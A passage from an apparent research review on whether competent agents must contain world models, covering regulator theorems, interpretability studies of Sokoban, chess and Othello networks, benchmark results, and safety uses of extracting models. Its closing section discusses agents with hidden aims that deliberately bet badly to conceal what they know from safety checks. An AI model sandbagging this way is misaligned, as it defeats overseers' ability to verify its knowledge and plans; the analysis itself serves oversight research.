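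The theorem also allows tables on both sides of the memory. In the example, one table with eight rows could turn each sequence of results into a label, and another could list a response for each label and game. The agent would then satisfy the theorem perfectly without calculating any odds. M encodes beliefs about S, which are beliefs about the effects of actions only if S includes those effects, as it does here. If S were only the present position of a hidden object, M would encode nothing about where the object will go next.

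Each of Wentworth's conditions is also demanding. An agent with just one more bit of memory can keep the raw record of its three attempts and never summarise it. Real tasks may not be varied enough to make every difference in probability matter. If every game depends on the same few facts, the summary can ignore everything else. *Some Remarks on Regulator Theorems No One Asked For* similarly points out that a good value function is enough.

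Nayebi's result about agents that merge two histories in memory doesn't assume perfect choices or minimal storage, but an agent that remembers everything also satisfies it. Nayebi also shows that if two agents' memories are minimal, containing only the distinctions the tests require, and their failure rates can be brought arbitrarily close to zero, then the memories are the same up to a relabelling.

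### Simple worlds with complicated policies

Counting table entries is of little use when an environment has infinitely many states. The agent then needs a formula or a neural network, and the question is whether the dynamics or the policy has the shorter one. *On the Expressivity of Neural Networks for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Dong, Luo and Ma, 2019) constructs a family of environments in which the dynamics have a far shorter one than the policy.

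Each state in their construction is a number between 0 and 1, written in binary as a string of zeros and ones after the point. One action doubles the number and drops anything before the point, which shifts the string one place to the left. The other does the same and also adds 2⁻ᴴ, which flips the digit in place H (ignoring carries). H is 1/(1 − γ), roughly the number of steps over which rewards still count. The agent earns a reward of 1 whenever the first digit is 1 and receives a small penalty each time it takes the second action.

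A digit that the agent flips now reaches the first place, and so affects the reward, only many steps later. The best policy is to flip whenever the incoming digit would otherwise be 0, which depends on digit H + 1 of the current state. With γ = 0.95, H is 20, and the best policy switches between actions about two million times as the state runs from 0 to 1. In contrast, the graph of the dynamics for either action has at most three straight pieces. Any policy that earns at least 92% of the best achievable reward also needs a number of pieces that grows exponentially with H.

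Dong and colleagues found such environments among randomly generated ones. They generated 1,000 environments with dynamics of at most four pieces and a horizon of ten steps, and in 8.6% of them the best policy had more than 100 pieces. When they generated dynamics that rose and fell more often, 68.7% of the environments had best policies with more than 1,000 pieces. They then trained DQN on one environment whose best policy had 765 pieces. It failed to find a nearly optimal policy even with 16,384 hidden units and a million runs through the environment. Adding a planner that used learned dynamics to look three steps ahead brought the same agent close to the optimum.

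Planning of this kind saves memory but takes more computation. Dong and colleagues prove that looking k steps ahead divides the number of pieces the stored Q-function needs by 2ᵏ. With H = 20, ten steps of planning reduce that number from about two million to about two thousand. But a planner that tries every sequence of ten actions has to check 1,024 of them before each move.

These results depend on what counts as a short description. The rule "flip if digit H + 1 is 0" states the best policy completely and is no longer than a description of the dynamics. The policy has millions of pieces only when it must be drawn as a graph or computed by a network with few layers. Dong and colleagues note that a network with H layers, which imitates repeated Bellman updates, could represent the Q-function compactly, but they found such networks hard to train even on a toy problem.

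A similar condition applies to the proof by Zhu, Huang and Russell (2023) in *On Representation Complexity of Model-based and Model-free Reinforcement Learning*, which concerns circuits of logic gates with a fixed number of layers. In a broad class of environments, small circuits of this kind can compute the transitions and rewards, but the optimal Q-function requires exponentially large ones. *Rethinking Model-based, Policy-based, and Value-based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) adds policies to the comparison and suggests that the model is easiest to represent, followed by the best policy and then the optimal values. This is nearly the reverse of how much each one reveals about the world. A policy contains less information than the transition function, but it may be much harder to represent because it contains the results of planning, not just the facts needed to plan.

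The evidence from more realistic tasks is mixed. On simulated robots, Zhu, Huang and Russell found that neural networks were consistently better at approximating the transitions and rewards than at approximating the optimal Q-function. Dong and colleagues, however, looked for realistic tasks in which the optimal Q-function was too complicated for a large network and found none. On tasks such as turning a cube in a robot hand, model-free training with enough data matched the best known results. Planning made learning faster but did not improve final performance. The two findings are compatible, since a Q-function with sizeable errors still leads to good actions if it ranks them correctly.

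### Many variables and limited data

A model has the clearest advantage in environments made of many loosely connected parts. Sun and colleagues use environments whose states consist of variables, each depending on only a few others. Suppose there are 20 yes-or-no variables, each influenced by one variable and by which of two actions the agent takes. A model can describe everything that can happen with 80 probabilities. The environment has about a million states, so a table for even a single task has about a million rows.

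An agent can store those 80 numbers, and so have a complete and accurate model of the environment, yet still be unable to work out what to do. Sun and colleagues cite earlier proofs that planning in such environments is NP-hard, meaning no known method is fast in every case, and that the best policy may not fit into any circuit of reasonable size. When no small circuit computes the best policy, an agent short of both memory and time cannot act optimally, whatever it stores.

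A model can also reduce the amount of data a learner needs, as with the combination locks. Sun and colleagues prove that, for a lock with H steps, the number of attempts needed grows polynomially with H for a learner that considers candidate models, but as 2ᴴ for one restricted to the values of candidate Q-functions. If the restricted learner makes far fewer attempts, then in some environment of the family it has at least a one-in-three chance of choosing a policy that falls more than 0.5 short of the best, where total reward is at most 1. Dong and colleagues mention a simpler reason for a gap in linear control problems. At each step, a learner of the dynamics can learn from every dimension of the new state, while a Q-learner gets a single number.

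As Sun and colleagues point out, the comparison somewhat favours the model-based learner. That learner starts with a set of candidates that includes the true model, which is a stronger assumption than including the true Q-function. Giving the model-free learner a richer set of candidate functions can reveal the hidden details of the state and remove the model-based learner's advantage. In environments small enough for tables, the best methods of both kinds need almost the same amount of data.

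### When a rule of thumb is shorter

Dong and colleagues note that some parts of the state may be arbitrarily hard to predict while the reward depends only on the rest. For example, a robot carrying parcels down a corridor may pass a window overlooking a busy street. To predict its next camera image, it would need a model of traffic and weather, which it doesn't need to carry the parcels. The gaze rule for catching a ball is short for a related reason, since the fielder doesn't need to know the wind or the strength of gravity as long as the ball stays within reach.

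Even when everything in the environment matters, an agent with only a few tasks needs less memory for separate tables than for a model. In the environment with 20 states and 5 actions, tables for up to 327 tasks take up less room than the transition function. An agent that must quickly reach any of the 20 states on request needs 20 tables, which take up less than 1,000 bits, about a sixteenth of the memory the transition function needs. Tables for related tasks also overlap, so a clever joint encoding would raise the break-even point above 327 tasks. The planner also needs memory for its planning program, which raises the break-even point further.

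Compression favours a model when the tasks are many and varied, a few simple parts generate the environment's behaviour, and the agent has time to calculate before it acts. It favours a rule of thumb when there are few tasks, a lot of irrelevant detail or very little time. An agent that faces both situations could plan its route through an unfamiliar building with a map but steer around chairs by a fixed rule, because it meets chairs constantly and has a fraction of a second to avoid each one.

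## What trained model-free agents turn out to contain

Limits on memory and data make a model useful to learn, but they don't show that training produces one. Researchers have checked by examining networks trained without a model, mostly using probes and interventions. A probe is a small classifier trained to read a fact, such as the position of a game piece, from a network's activations. An intervention changes the activations to see whether the network's behaviour changes to match. Of the four standards, probes test whether something is represented, and interventions test whether it is used.

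### Plans in a Sokoban player

In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes boxes around a grid onto target squares but can't pull them, so one wrong push may make the puzzle unsolvable. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied a DRC network trained on the game by model-free reinforcement learning for 250 million steps. The boards were eight squares by eight, with four boxes and four targets. The network runs three rounds of internal computation before each move, and its memory has the same layout as the board, with 32 numbers for every square in each of three layers.

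Each probe took as input the 32 numbers for one square. One kind predicted in which direction a box would next leave the square, if one ever did. Another predicted from which side the player would next step onto it. Both kinds did far better than probes given only the board, so the network itself had done most of the computation needed for the predictions. The predictions for all the squares usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. When the researchers made the agent stand still for its first five steps, which gave it 15 extra rounds of computation, these routes became more accurate.

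Bush and colleagues then tried to change the routes. They built levels with a short and a long way to the same result. They added the probe's pattern for "never" to the squares on the short way, and its pattern for the desired direction at the start of the long way. When they added these patterns in the last layer, the agent walked the long way in 98.8% of attempts and pushed a box the long way in 80.6%. With random patterns of the same size, the rates were 27.8% and 4.1%.

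The network therefore represents a plan and uses it, but a plan is not a transition function. The probes show where boxes will go given what the agent is about to do, while a transition function also covers pushes the agent will never make. In principle, a network could produce good routes by matching the walls to layouts it had encountered before, without computing where a bad push would lead. Bush and colleagues count an agent as planning only if it evaluates its routes by their predicted consequences. Their evidence that the network does this is mostly examples in which a decoded route turns out to be blocked and the network replaces it with another.

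Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues found more direct evidence in the weights of a DRC network trained on slightly larger boards (*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, 2025). They call the values of any one of the 32 numbers across the whole board a channel, and they could read most channels without a probe. For example, a high value at a square in a "box right" channel means a box on that square will go right. Of the 96 channels in the three layers, 59 carry routes of this kind. Wiping the stored contents of those 59 cut the share of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37.

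The weights between neighbouring squares show how the routes grow. In a "box right" channel, activity on one square raises the activity on the next square to the right, which is where the box would land. Similar weights extend routes backwards from the targets. Walls and other obstacles lower the activity, and the low values spread back along a route until it disappears. When two routes are possible for the same box, the stronger one suppresses the weaker.

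Taufeeque and colleagues rightly call these weights part of a learned transition model. The weights apply on every square, including along routes the network later abandons, so they cover pushes that never happen. The network also uses them. When the researchers made them 1.4 times as strong, the network solved a 40-by-40 level, although it had trained only on 10-by-10 boards. Four more networks trained from other random starting points contained the same kind of weights.

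This is still only part of a transition function, since it covers only where a pushed box lands and what blocks it. The network's design also helped, because a DRC network applies the same weights to every square and so has to learn the effect of a push only once. Strengthening the weights leaves the rule they express unchanged, so a stricter test of whether the agent uses that rule would redirect them. For instance, the weights could be changed so that a push to the right activated the square two places along, to see whether the agent then planned as if boxes slid two squares.

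The agent had one task, in the sense that its reward never changed, but it faced many different problems because each level has different walls, boxes and targets. That may be why training produced something reusable. The same result would be more surprising in a network trained on only one level.

### Recovering a model from learned values

Letcher and colleagues worked from the outputs of model-free agents, whereas the Sokoban studies needed access to the network's internals. They introduce P-learning, which runs Q-learning in reverse. It starts with a guess at the transition function and adjusts it until the Bellman equation holds for the agent's Q-values and the known rewards.

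One of their agents controlled Reacher, a simulated arm with two joints, and had learned to bring its fingertip to any of four places. Its Q-values were poor, with a normalised squared error of 0.57 (0 is perfect), but the recovered transition function had an error of only 0.00012. The researchers then trained new policies entirely inside the recovered model, for goals the agent had never pursued. One was to make the joints turn at a certain speed, whereas the original goals concerned only position. The new policies were close to optimal in the real environment.

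Bad values probably yield such a good model because Q-learning makes values consistent with one another before it makes them correct. Away from the goal the reward is zero, so the Bellman equation requires only that Q(s,a) equal γ times the best Q-value in the next state. If all of these Q-values are 30% too low, the equation still holds and identifies the same next state.

The number of goals mattered roughly as the theorems predict. In a small grid of four rooms, one goal was enough when moves were deterministic, four when wind could blow the agent off course, and 20 when the agent could be teleported. On Reacher, Letcher and colleagues also compared networks of many sizes. The better a network performed, the more accurate the model recovered from it (rank correlation 0.98).

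Letcher and colleagues trained one agent to drive a car in a valley to target positions and another to bring it to target speeds. The models recovered from the two agents were about 42 times closer to each other than to the car's true dynamics. The researchers take this as a sign that agents with very different aims can hold nearly the same model. But the errors the two models share could also come from the recovery method or from the agents' common network design.

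These models count as recoverable under the standards, but P-learning needs the agent's Q-values as well as its behaviour to recover them. The experiments don't show that the agents used the models, since an agent can pick the action with the highest Q-value without working out the next state. Richens and colleagues' procedure needs only the policy, but the agents in their experiment already planned with a model. Nobody appears to have tried the procedure on agents trained without one.

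Weaker evidence comes from testing whether an agent's values respond sensibly to changes in the situation. Naderi, Akherati and Chen (2026), in *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function*, trained a model-free agent on Crafter, a simplified, two-dimensional version of Minecraft in which collecting a diamond requires an iron pickaxe. They edited game states to add or remove the diamond and the pickaxe, giving four versions of each state. The version with both had the highest value in 95.6% of cases, compared with 25% expected from random ordering. A similar test with iron and a stone pickaxe succeeded in 87.7% of cases, and the value was higher for a ripe plant than for an unripe one in 99.3%.

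Naderi and colleagues conclude that the value function has learned the rules of the game and not just correlations with reward. Their tests rule out the simplest correlation, in which any diamond raises the value, but not a slightly more complicated one, in which a diamond together with an iron pickaxe raises it. That pairing is itself a good sign of coming reward, so a value function can learn it without predicting what happens when the agent swings the pickaxe.

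Each achievement in Crafter gives a reward only once, and the agent has no memory of what it has already done, so its value function uses the inventory as a substitute. The study also found that giving an agent the inventory of a later stage lowered its predicted value in both early and late scenes in 89.1% of the pairs tested. Using the inventory this way helps predict the remaining reward, and it depends on the reward rule as much as on how the world works. The study therefore shows that the value function keeps distinctions that matter for its one task, which is close to decision-sufficiency, but not that the agent contains a transition function.

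### Chess without search

Chess programs traditionally choose moves by searching through possible continuations, which requires the rules of the game. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) trained a network to play without searching. They used the chess engine Stockfish to estimate the chance of winning after every legal move in positions from 10 million human games, which gave 15.3 billion values. A transformer with 270 million parameters learned to predict these values and played the move with the highest prediction. It reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2895 in fast online games against people.

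| Player | Searches while playing | Puzzles solved | Rating in a tournament between programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruoss and colleagues' largest network | no | 95.4% | 2299 |
| Leela's policy network alone | no | 88.6% | 2292 |
| Leela with search | yes | 99.6% | 2858 |
| Stockfish, as used to produce the training values | yes | 99.8% | 2711 |

The network can't have reached this level by memorising positions, because almost every game soon reaches positions that were not in the training data. Its skill still depends on a planner, because its training values came from an engine that searches with the exact rules. The network is an approximate Q-function that compresses the results of that search. Its rating shows only that this Q-function is nearly decision-sufficient for one task, not what the network computes internally.

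The best evidence on that question comes from the open-source engine Leela Chess Zero. Like Ruoss and colleagues' network, Leela's policy network learned from search. Leela plays games against itself, choosing moves by tree search, and the network learns to predict how often the search tried each move. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026) describes the released network as the product of supervised distillation rather than an online reinforcement-learning loop. The network is therefore model-free only in the sense that it plays without an explicit model.

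Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, looked for traces of future moves in Leela. They used about 22,500 puzzles that Leela solves and a weaker network doesn't. Leela keeps a separate set of activations for each square of the board. For each puzzle, they ran Leela again on a slightly altered position and copied the activations for one square from that run into the run on the original position.

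Apart from the altered square and the destination of the immediate move, the most important square was the one the player would move to after the opponent's reply. Replacing that square's activations in a middle layer reduced the odds of the correct move about as much as a fall in probability from 50% to 13% would. The most important of the remaining squares had less than a third of that effect, measured in log odds. A probe could also predict that later move from the activations with 92% accuracy.

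As with Sokoban, representing a future move is different from representing what moves do. But Jenner and colleagues also found 78 attention heads, the units that pass information between squares, whose connections resemble the legal moves of a knight, bishop or rook. They suggest that the network uses these heads partly to work out what a piece could do from its new square. Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, broke a newer Leela network into simpler components and found some that mark the squares a particular piece can reach. This knowledge of how pieces move is part of the transition function of chess, but neither study found a component that generates the complete next board.

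In later work, *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) found traces of moves up to the seventh, counting both players' moves, and signs that the network represents alternative lines of play. But the traces depended strongly on the type of position. The attention head that best carried information back from future moves mattered a lot when the opponent's reply captured the piece that had just moved, and much less otherwise. If Leela has a model of where a game is going, that model works only in some positions.

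The network also sometimes computes the right move without playing it. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) converted the activations at each layer into a choice of move. In thousands of puzzles, the right move ranked first in a middle layer but not in the final output. About 46% of these puzzles ended in checkmate. The signs of look-ahead were present as usual, but the last layers shifted towards safer moves. When the researchers pushed the activations away from this preference for safety, the network solved 71.7% of the puzzles it had missed.

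The training target doesn't explain these mistakes. Sandmann and colleagues ran Leela's self-play search on the missed puzzles, and it put 93% of its visits on the correct move. In 97% of the puzzles, the network's own estimate of who is winning also favoured the position after the correct move. Lin and colleagues report a similar case in the newer network, which gave an immediate checkmate a probability of 28.8% and a pawn capture 35.8%. They trace the mistake to components that give too much weight to defence.

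Even in puzzles that Leela gets wrong, cutting a single connection that carries look-ahead information makes it less likely to play the right move. This matters for the standard of use, because it shows that the look-ahead has some influence on the move, though not enough to decide it. Richens and colleagues concede that behaviour can reveal less than an agent contains, and these puzzles are an example, since someone who watched only Leela's moves would conclude that it had missed the winning line.

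### Good prediction without the mechanism

Networks that predict sequences have no goals, but they raise the same question about what a network contains once it performs well. The standard example is a network that learned the board game Othello from lists of moves. In Othello, a player places a disc to trap a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) trained a network on such lists without giving it the rules or any information about the board. In the version that most later work studies, the moves were random legal ones, as *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) explains, so the network learned to predict which moves were legal, not how to win.

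More than 99% of the Othello network's predicted moves are legal. Probes can read the state of the board from its activations, and changing the activations along the directions the probes found changes the predicted moves. The activations also encode which discs each move turns over. The network therefore represents the current board, uses it to predict moves, and represents part of how a move changes the board. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) cites this kind of work as evidence that language models can internalise the rules of a complex system rather than merely memorise patterns.

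The opposing view, that such a network is a collection of local rules, is compatible with this one. One rule might be that a square is legal if it is empty, the next two squares along a diagonal hold the opponent's discs, and the square after those holds the player's own. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) looks for individual neurons that follow rules of this type. It also summarises earlier findings that the network first updates its representation of the board and then uses it to predict legal moves. Local rules could make that prediction. Sokoban's transition function is itself a set of local rules, such as that a pushed box moves one square. The important distinction is between rules that describe how the world changes and rules that only describe which output to give.

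Behavioural tests suggest that whether a trained network contains a world model depends partly on its training data. If an Othello network tracks the board, it should make the same predictions after two openings that lead to the same position. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* ran this test on two Othello networks, along with a test of whether they tell different boards apart. The network trained on random legal games did well on both tests, but the one trained on championship games did not, perhaps because good players avoid most of the positions that would expose its mistakes.

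*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* tests what trained networks carry over to new tasks, with Othello as one case. For each of many made-up tasks, Vafa and colleagues gave a trained network a small set of examples in which the answer depended only on the board, then checked its answers for other boards. A network that relies on the board should treat two move lists alike when they lead to the same board and differently when they don't. The Othello networks instead tended to group boards that had the same legal moves.

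Their training rewarded that distinction. The distinction resembles the loosest rule for merging states discussed earlier, which keeps only the best action. The result also shows a limit of the probes, since a probe can recover the complete board from a network's activations even if the network relies on something coarser when it learns a new task.

Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer on simulated planetary orbits, and it accurately predicted orbits even in solar systems it had never seen. But when they gave it a few examples of the force on a planet and asked it to predict the rest, it did poorly. The formula they found to fit its force predictions did not resemble Newton's law of gravity, and it changed with the sample of solar systems.

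This result is strong evidence that a network can predict well without learning the underlying mechanics, but weaker evidence that this network lacked a model in the sense used here. The simulation left out the planets' pull on one another, so each planet followed a fixed curve. A network can work out the next point on such a curve from the earlier ones without representing force, much as Kepler described the orbits before Newton explained them. It would then have a good transition function for positions but no theory of what causes the motion. The difference shows up only when the task changes, and this network was trained on a single task with no actions to take.

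### What probes and interventions can establish

Reading a state from a network's activations doesn't show that the network can predict how the state will change. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, demonstrate this with a simulated pole balancing on a cart. They let a planner use the true simulator but added noise to the simulator's predictions. Because the noise affected only the predictions, probes could still read the current state perfectly, but the planner performed worse.

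Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider then tested three kinds of agent that do have an explicit learned model, on three simple control problems. They fed each model a sequence of actions and compared the states it predicted with those it inferred from what happened. Two of them, DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2, could perform their task well even though their models predicted badly. When the agents learned from images, the predictions for the cart and pole went wrong within 30 steps, or 0.6 seconds. The models usually represented positions better than speeds.

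The test used random actions, so it may have led the models into situations that a skilled agent seldom meets. Even so, agents built around a model could succeed with a poor one, whereas the Sokoban network was trained without a model and contained a useful part of one. We therefore can't tell what an agent contains from whether it is called model-free or model-based.

An intervention can fail because it targets the wrong activations, even when the network does use what the researchers are looking for. In Sokoban, patterns taken from probes steered the agent's own movements in 20.7% of attempts, while changing the channels that Taufeeque and colleagues had identified did so in 53.2%. The probes had given weight to channels that merely correlated with the plan. A successful intervention also doesn't prove that the network normally relies on the representation, as the work on rhyming showed.

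The choice of test cases matters too. Jenner and colleagues picked puzzles that were hard to solve without looking ahead, and they don't claim that Leela looks ahead in every position. Their result is good evidence that look-ahead can arise, but little evidence of how often it does. Negative results depend just as much on what researchers look for. A network that doesn't extrapolate according to Newton's laws may still follow some other description that nobody has tested.

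As with working planners, more examples of such networks would not prove that competence *requires* a model. Letcher and colleagues found a correlation between performance and the accuracy of the recovered model, which is the closest thing to a general pattern, but it comes from networks of one type in one environment. A counterexample is also hard to establish, because researchers would have to show that the agent has no model anywhere inside it. DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 look like candidates because they can do well with inaccurate models, but Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider point out that these agents' policy and value networks may hold the predictive information that the explicit models lack.

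## What the theorems allow one to infer about capable AI

Examining a network's activations takes access to its weights and a lot of work, and the results are often ambiguous. It would be much easier to infer from a system's performance that it has a model of its world. With the help of Theorem 1, the argument would run as follows:

1. For each goal in some set, the system's failure rate is at most δ, and δ is below 1.
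2. The set includes bets on how often each transition will happen.
3. The bets cover enough attempts to make the error small.
4. The environment is finite, its probabilities do not change, the system sees its full state, and every state is reachable from every other.
5. So the system's policy determines the transition function to within a known error.

The argument is valid, with some adjustments for systems that choose at random. But "this system is highly capable" is not one of its premises, and the evidence from late 2026 only partly supports the premises it does have.

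### Winning unfamiliar games

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based puzzle games without instructions, so players have to find out by experiment what the controls do and what counts as winning. The ARC Prize Foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes the games as a test of whether agents can build internal models of how an environment works. When the games appeared in March 2026, people could solve all of them and the best AI models scored under 1%. By 17 November, ARC Prize's *Results* page listed OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 100%, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%. Several other models from the same autumn scored below 10%.

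These games suit the theorem very well in one respect. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* notes that they are deterministic, so every transition probability P is either 0 or 1, which makes the factor P(1 − P) in the error bound zero. An agent with any failure rate below 1 has to bet correctly on whether a transition will happen, so its bet on a single attempt is enough to show whether it will.

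Premise 2 is the problem. The theorem requires many goals in one environment, but ARC-AGI-3 mostly has many environments with only a few goals each. Each level has one goal, though the levels of a game share its rules, which adds some variety. A player that wins a level must have handled the transitions along its own route correctly, but it may know nothing about a switch it never touched.

An agent in a new environment also has to learn how it works. The failure rate in Theorem 1 compares the agent with the best policy for its environment, which requires no further learning. An agent that had never tried action a in s1 could only guess when betting on its outcome, but it would bet well after 100 trials. Zhu adds that past transitions stay useful in an unknown environment even when the agent sees the full state, because they help to identify the dynamics. An observer could therefore recover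 a model from an agent that is still learning only by using its policy together with a record of its experience.

The best evidence that GPT-6 Astra modelled these games is what it wrote while playing. ARC Prize found that the model's notes recorded positions, rules and planned moves in its own algebraic shorthand. When it could run code, it wrote game-state models, search algorithms and planners. For a maze with guards, it wrote one program to solve the maze, others to handle combat and moving patrols, and another to check its predictions against what it observed. If the planners used the game-state models, as they appear to have done, then those models were both represented and used by the standards set out earlier, and we can infer this without a theorem.

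It is less clear which system contains the world model. GPT-6 Astra scored at most 62.7% when it could carry forward only the notes it chose to keep, and 99.9% when the set-up also preserved its reasoning between requests. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2's perfect score also depended on a special set-up. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a similar effect in the older GPT-5.6. In one game, no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level, but GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels once it could keep its reasoning and compress long histories. Whether a network meets a bound on its failure rate can therefore depend on the kind of memory it has. Theorem 1 applies to the network and its set-up together, and the network alone may not contain the world model.

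### Uneven results on real work

Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, tests models on work its own staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, October 2026) reported that the leading models earned 65% of the marks on average. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) tested six models, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged 17 points more than GPT-6.2 Astra, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark scores.

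These marks don't translate into a failure rate until whoever applies the theorem defines success, and the result here depends on that definition. If success means meeting the standard for employees, the models' failure rate on these tasks looks close to 1, and the theorem implies almost nothing. If success means earning half the marks, the failure rate might be quite low.

An average success rate also doesn't show whether Theorem 1 gives a guarantee, because that depends on the worst-case failure rate. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that in July 2026 Claude Fable 5 completed 15.8% of a set of real freelance projects as well as a paid professional had. Suppose that professionals always succeed. If Fable 5 had a 15.8% chance of success on every project, its failure rate would be 0.842 throughout. If that rate also held for the bets in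 Theorem 1, then with 100 attempts an observer could recover a probability of 0.8 to within about 0.1. But if Fable 5 always succeeded at 15.8% of the projects and never at the rest, its worst-case failure rate would be 1 and the theorem would give no guarantee.

The published average is consistent with both cases, though users' experience suggests something closer to the uneven one. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, finds that the newer Fable 5.2 is close to a human expert at most intellectual work on a computer, but well behind in important parts of many tasks. Nayebi's version of the theorem allows this sort of unevenness, but it requires a low average over bets about transitions, which an average over freelance projects does not provide.

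None of these failures shows that a system lacks a world model. Epoch found that AI models tended to rely on their first attempts and reuse existing ideas, and a system with an excellent model of its environment could do both.

### Long tasks in a partly hidden world

Leading models now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, but length alone does not settle the premise about depth. A long task reveals what probabilities an agent has learned only when the agent has to choose between courses of action according to their odds. Suppose instead that a job has 200 steps, each of which works with probability 0.8, and the agent can retry any step that fails. An agent that believed the probability was 0.3 would do exactly the same things and finish just as reliably.

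The premise about the environment fits worst. Zhu describes generalist agents as working in many environments that they see only partly, often with no easy way to start again. Nayebi explains that hidden states break the recovery procedure because the chances of winning each side of a bet become mixtures over all the states the agent might be in, and different hidden dynamics can produce identical behaviour on every goal up to a given depth. Real environments also allow irreversible actions. A coding agent that deletes the only copy of a file can't return to the earlier state, so a bet on 100 attempts from that state has no clear meaning.

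The theorem doesn't show that current systems have a complete model of their environment. It can support narrower claims, for example that a system's choices reveal the odds of a particular transition if it has bet well on that transition.

### When narrow skills add up

A general system might be a large collection of narrow modules, each trained for one job, with a router that selects a module based on the goal. The router and modules together count as one goal-conditioned policy, so the collection meets the premises if it handles the required goals well enough.

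Adding skills to an AI doesn't necessarily make it easier to infer transition probabilities from its choices. In the three-state process, a developer could add a module for every one-step goal and another for eventually reaching each state. Their choices would still fit any probability strictly between 0 and 1 for the transition from s1 to s3. Adding a module that chose well between taking a in s1 and lottery tickets with known odds would reveal the 0.8.

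The router's choices matter more than the number of modules. Suppose that the maintenance robot's repairs succeed with probability 0.512, and that today it could find an engineer with probability 0.9. A router that always tries the repair first has a failure rate of about 0.43, however good the two modules are. To choose well whatever the odds of finding an engineer, it needs to know how often repairs succeed. This is part of a transition function too, except that whole skills take the place of single actions:

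P(outcome | state, skill).

Theorem 1 can apply to this coarser process if the process satisfies the theorem's assumptions about the environment. A collection of skills may therefore contain a recoverable model of what its skills achieve long before it contains a recoverable model of what its elementary actions do. With 1,000 skills there are 10¹⁵ five-skill sequences, so a router that chose well among them could not store a separate answer for each.

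Nayebi's point about untested distinctions limits what anyone can infer from such a collection. An assistant could be good at booking flights and forecasting storms without any information about how storms delay flights, if no goal ever combined the two. Nayebi also proves that when tests fall into separate blocks, they favour a memory divided in the same way. High scores on a thousand separate benchmarks are therefore evidence of many partial models, but provide little evidence about whether those models are connected.

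### No model-free path

In *General agents need world models*, a conference poster about Theorem 1, Richens, Abel and colleagues conclude that there is no "model-free path to AGI" and advise researchers to concentrate on learning good world models.

If "contains" means "recoverable", the theorem constrains the trained agent but not the training method. A model-free method could satisfy it by producing an agent competent at enough deep goals, and the model recovered from the Reacher agent's Q-values suggests that such methods can acquire the necessary information. The theorem could even be an argument against building a model explicitly, because a competent agent would contain the information anyway. Richens and colleagues mention other advantages of explicit models, such as learning from less data and being easier to interpret, but those need separate arguments.

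The theorems still imply that an agent that meets their premises must acquire the information in the transition function, however it is trained. This requirement does not apply to agents built for one task or for one-step goals, so a developer who needs only a few hundred specialised agents may never need any of them to acquire that information.

### Extracting a model to check plans

Several proposals for AI safety require an accurate model of the environment, for instance to check that a plan is safe before an agent carries it out. But agents may soon be competent in domains that people can't model, so Richens and colleagues suggest extracting the model from the agent. This would work without access to the agent's weights. The model would also become more accurate as the agent got better at long tasks, which is when Richens and colleagues expect hidden misbehaviour to matter most.

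The guarantee holds only if someone knows that the agent is competent, and checking this may make extraction unnecessary. Suppose an observer watches the agent play ten bets of 100 attempts each on one transition. From those 1,000 attempts, the observer can estimate a probability of 0.8 directly, with a typical error of about 0.013. Extraction saves work only where the observer trusts the agent to be competent at goals nobody has watched it pursue.

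The observer must also know what the agent is trying to do. Planning derives a policy from an environment and a goal, and inverse reinforcement learning derives the goal from the environment and the policy. Richens and colleagues present their result as the remaining case, which derives the environment from the policy and the goal. Someone who suspects an agent of hidden aims doesn't know its goal, and so lacks one of the two inputs this derivation needs.

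Suppose that in the ten-attempt bets an agent prefers action a, and takes it whenever that side of the bet has at least a 30% chance of winning. It will switch at 7 instead of 8, so the observer will record a probability of 0.7 and see no sign of the preference. Safety checks most need to catch agents that deliberately bet badly to hide what they know, but the guarantee doesn't cover these agents because they exceed the bound on the failure rate.

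The estimates can also miss rare disasters. Suppose each step of a 1,000-step plan has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing a disaster. Bets over 100 attempts would yield an estimate of zero for that chance, so the plan would look perfectly safe, though its overall chance of disaster is 63%.

Even an exact transition function doesn't answer every question about safety. Richens and colleagues mention harm as a concept that safety methods might define using a model, and judging harm often involves asking what would have happened to the same person otherwise. Suppose the survival rate is 50% with a treatment and 50% without it. The treatment may have no effect, or it may save everyone who would have died and kill everyone who would have lived. The transition function is the same in both cases. Nayebi proves more generally that recovering the effects of actions does not settle such counterfactual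 questions without further assumptions.

Extraction looks more promising for small environments with explicit goals. Richens and colleagues note that some existing agents follow instructions written in temporal logic, the language their theorem uses for goals, and suggest debugging these agents by recovering their world models.

### The learnability of the world as a limit

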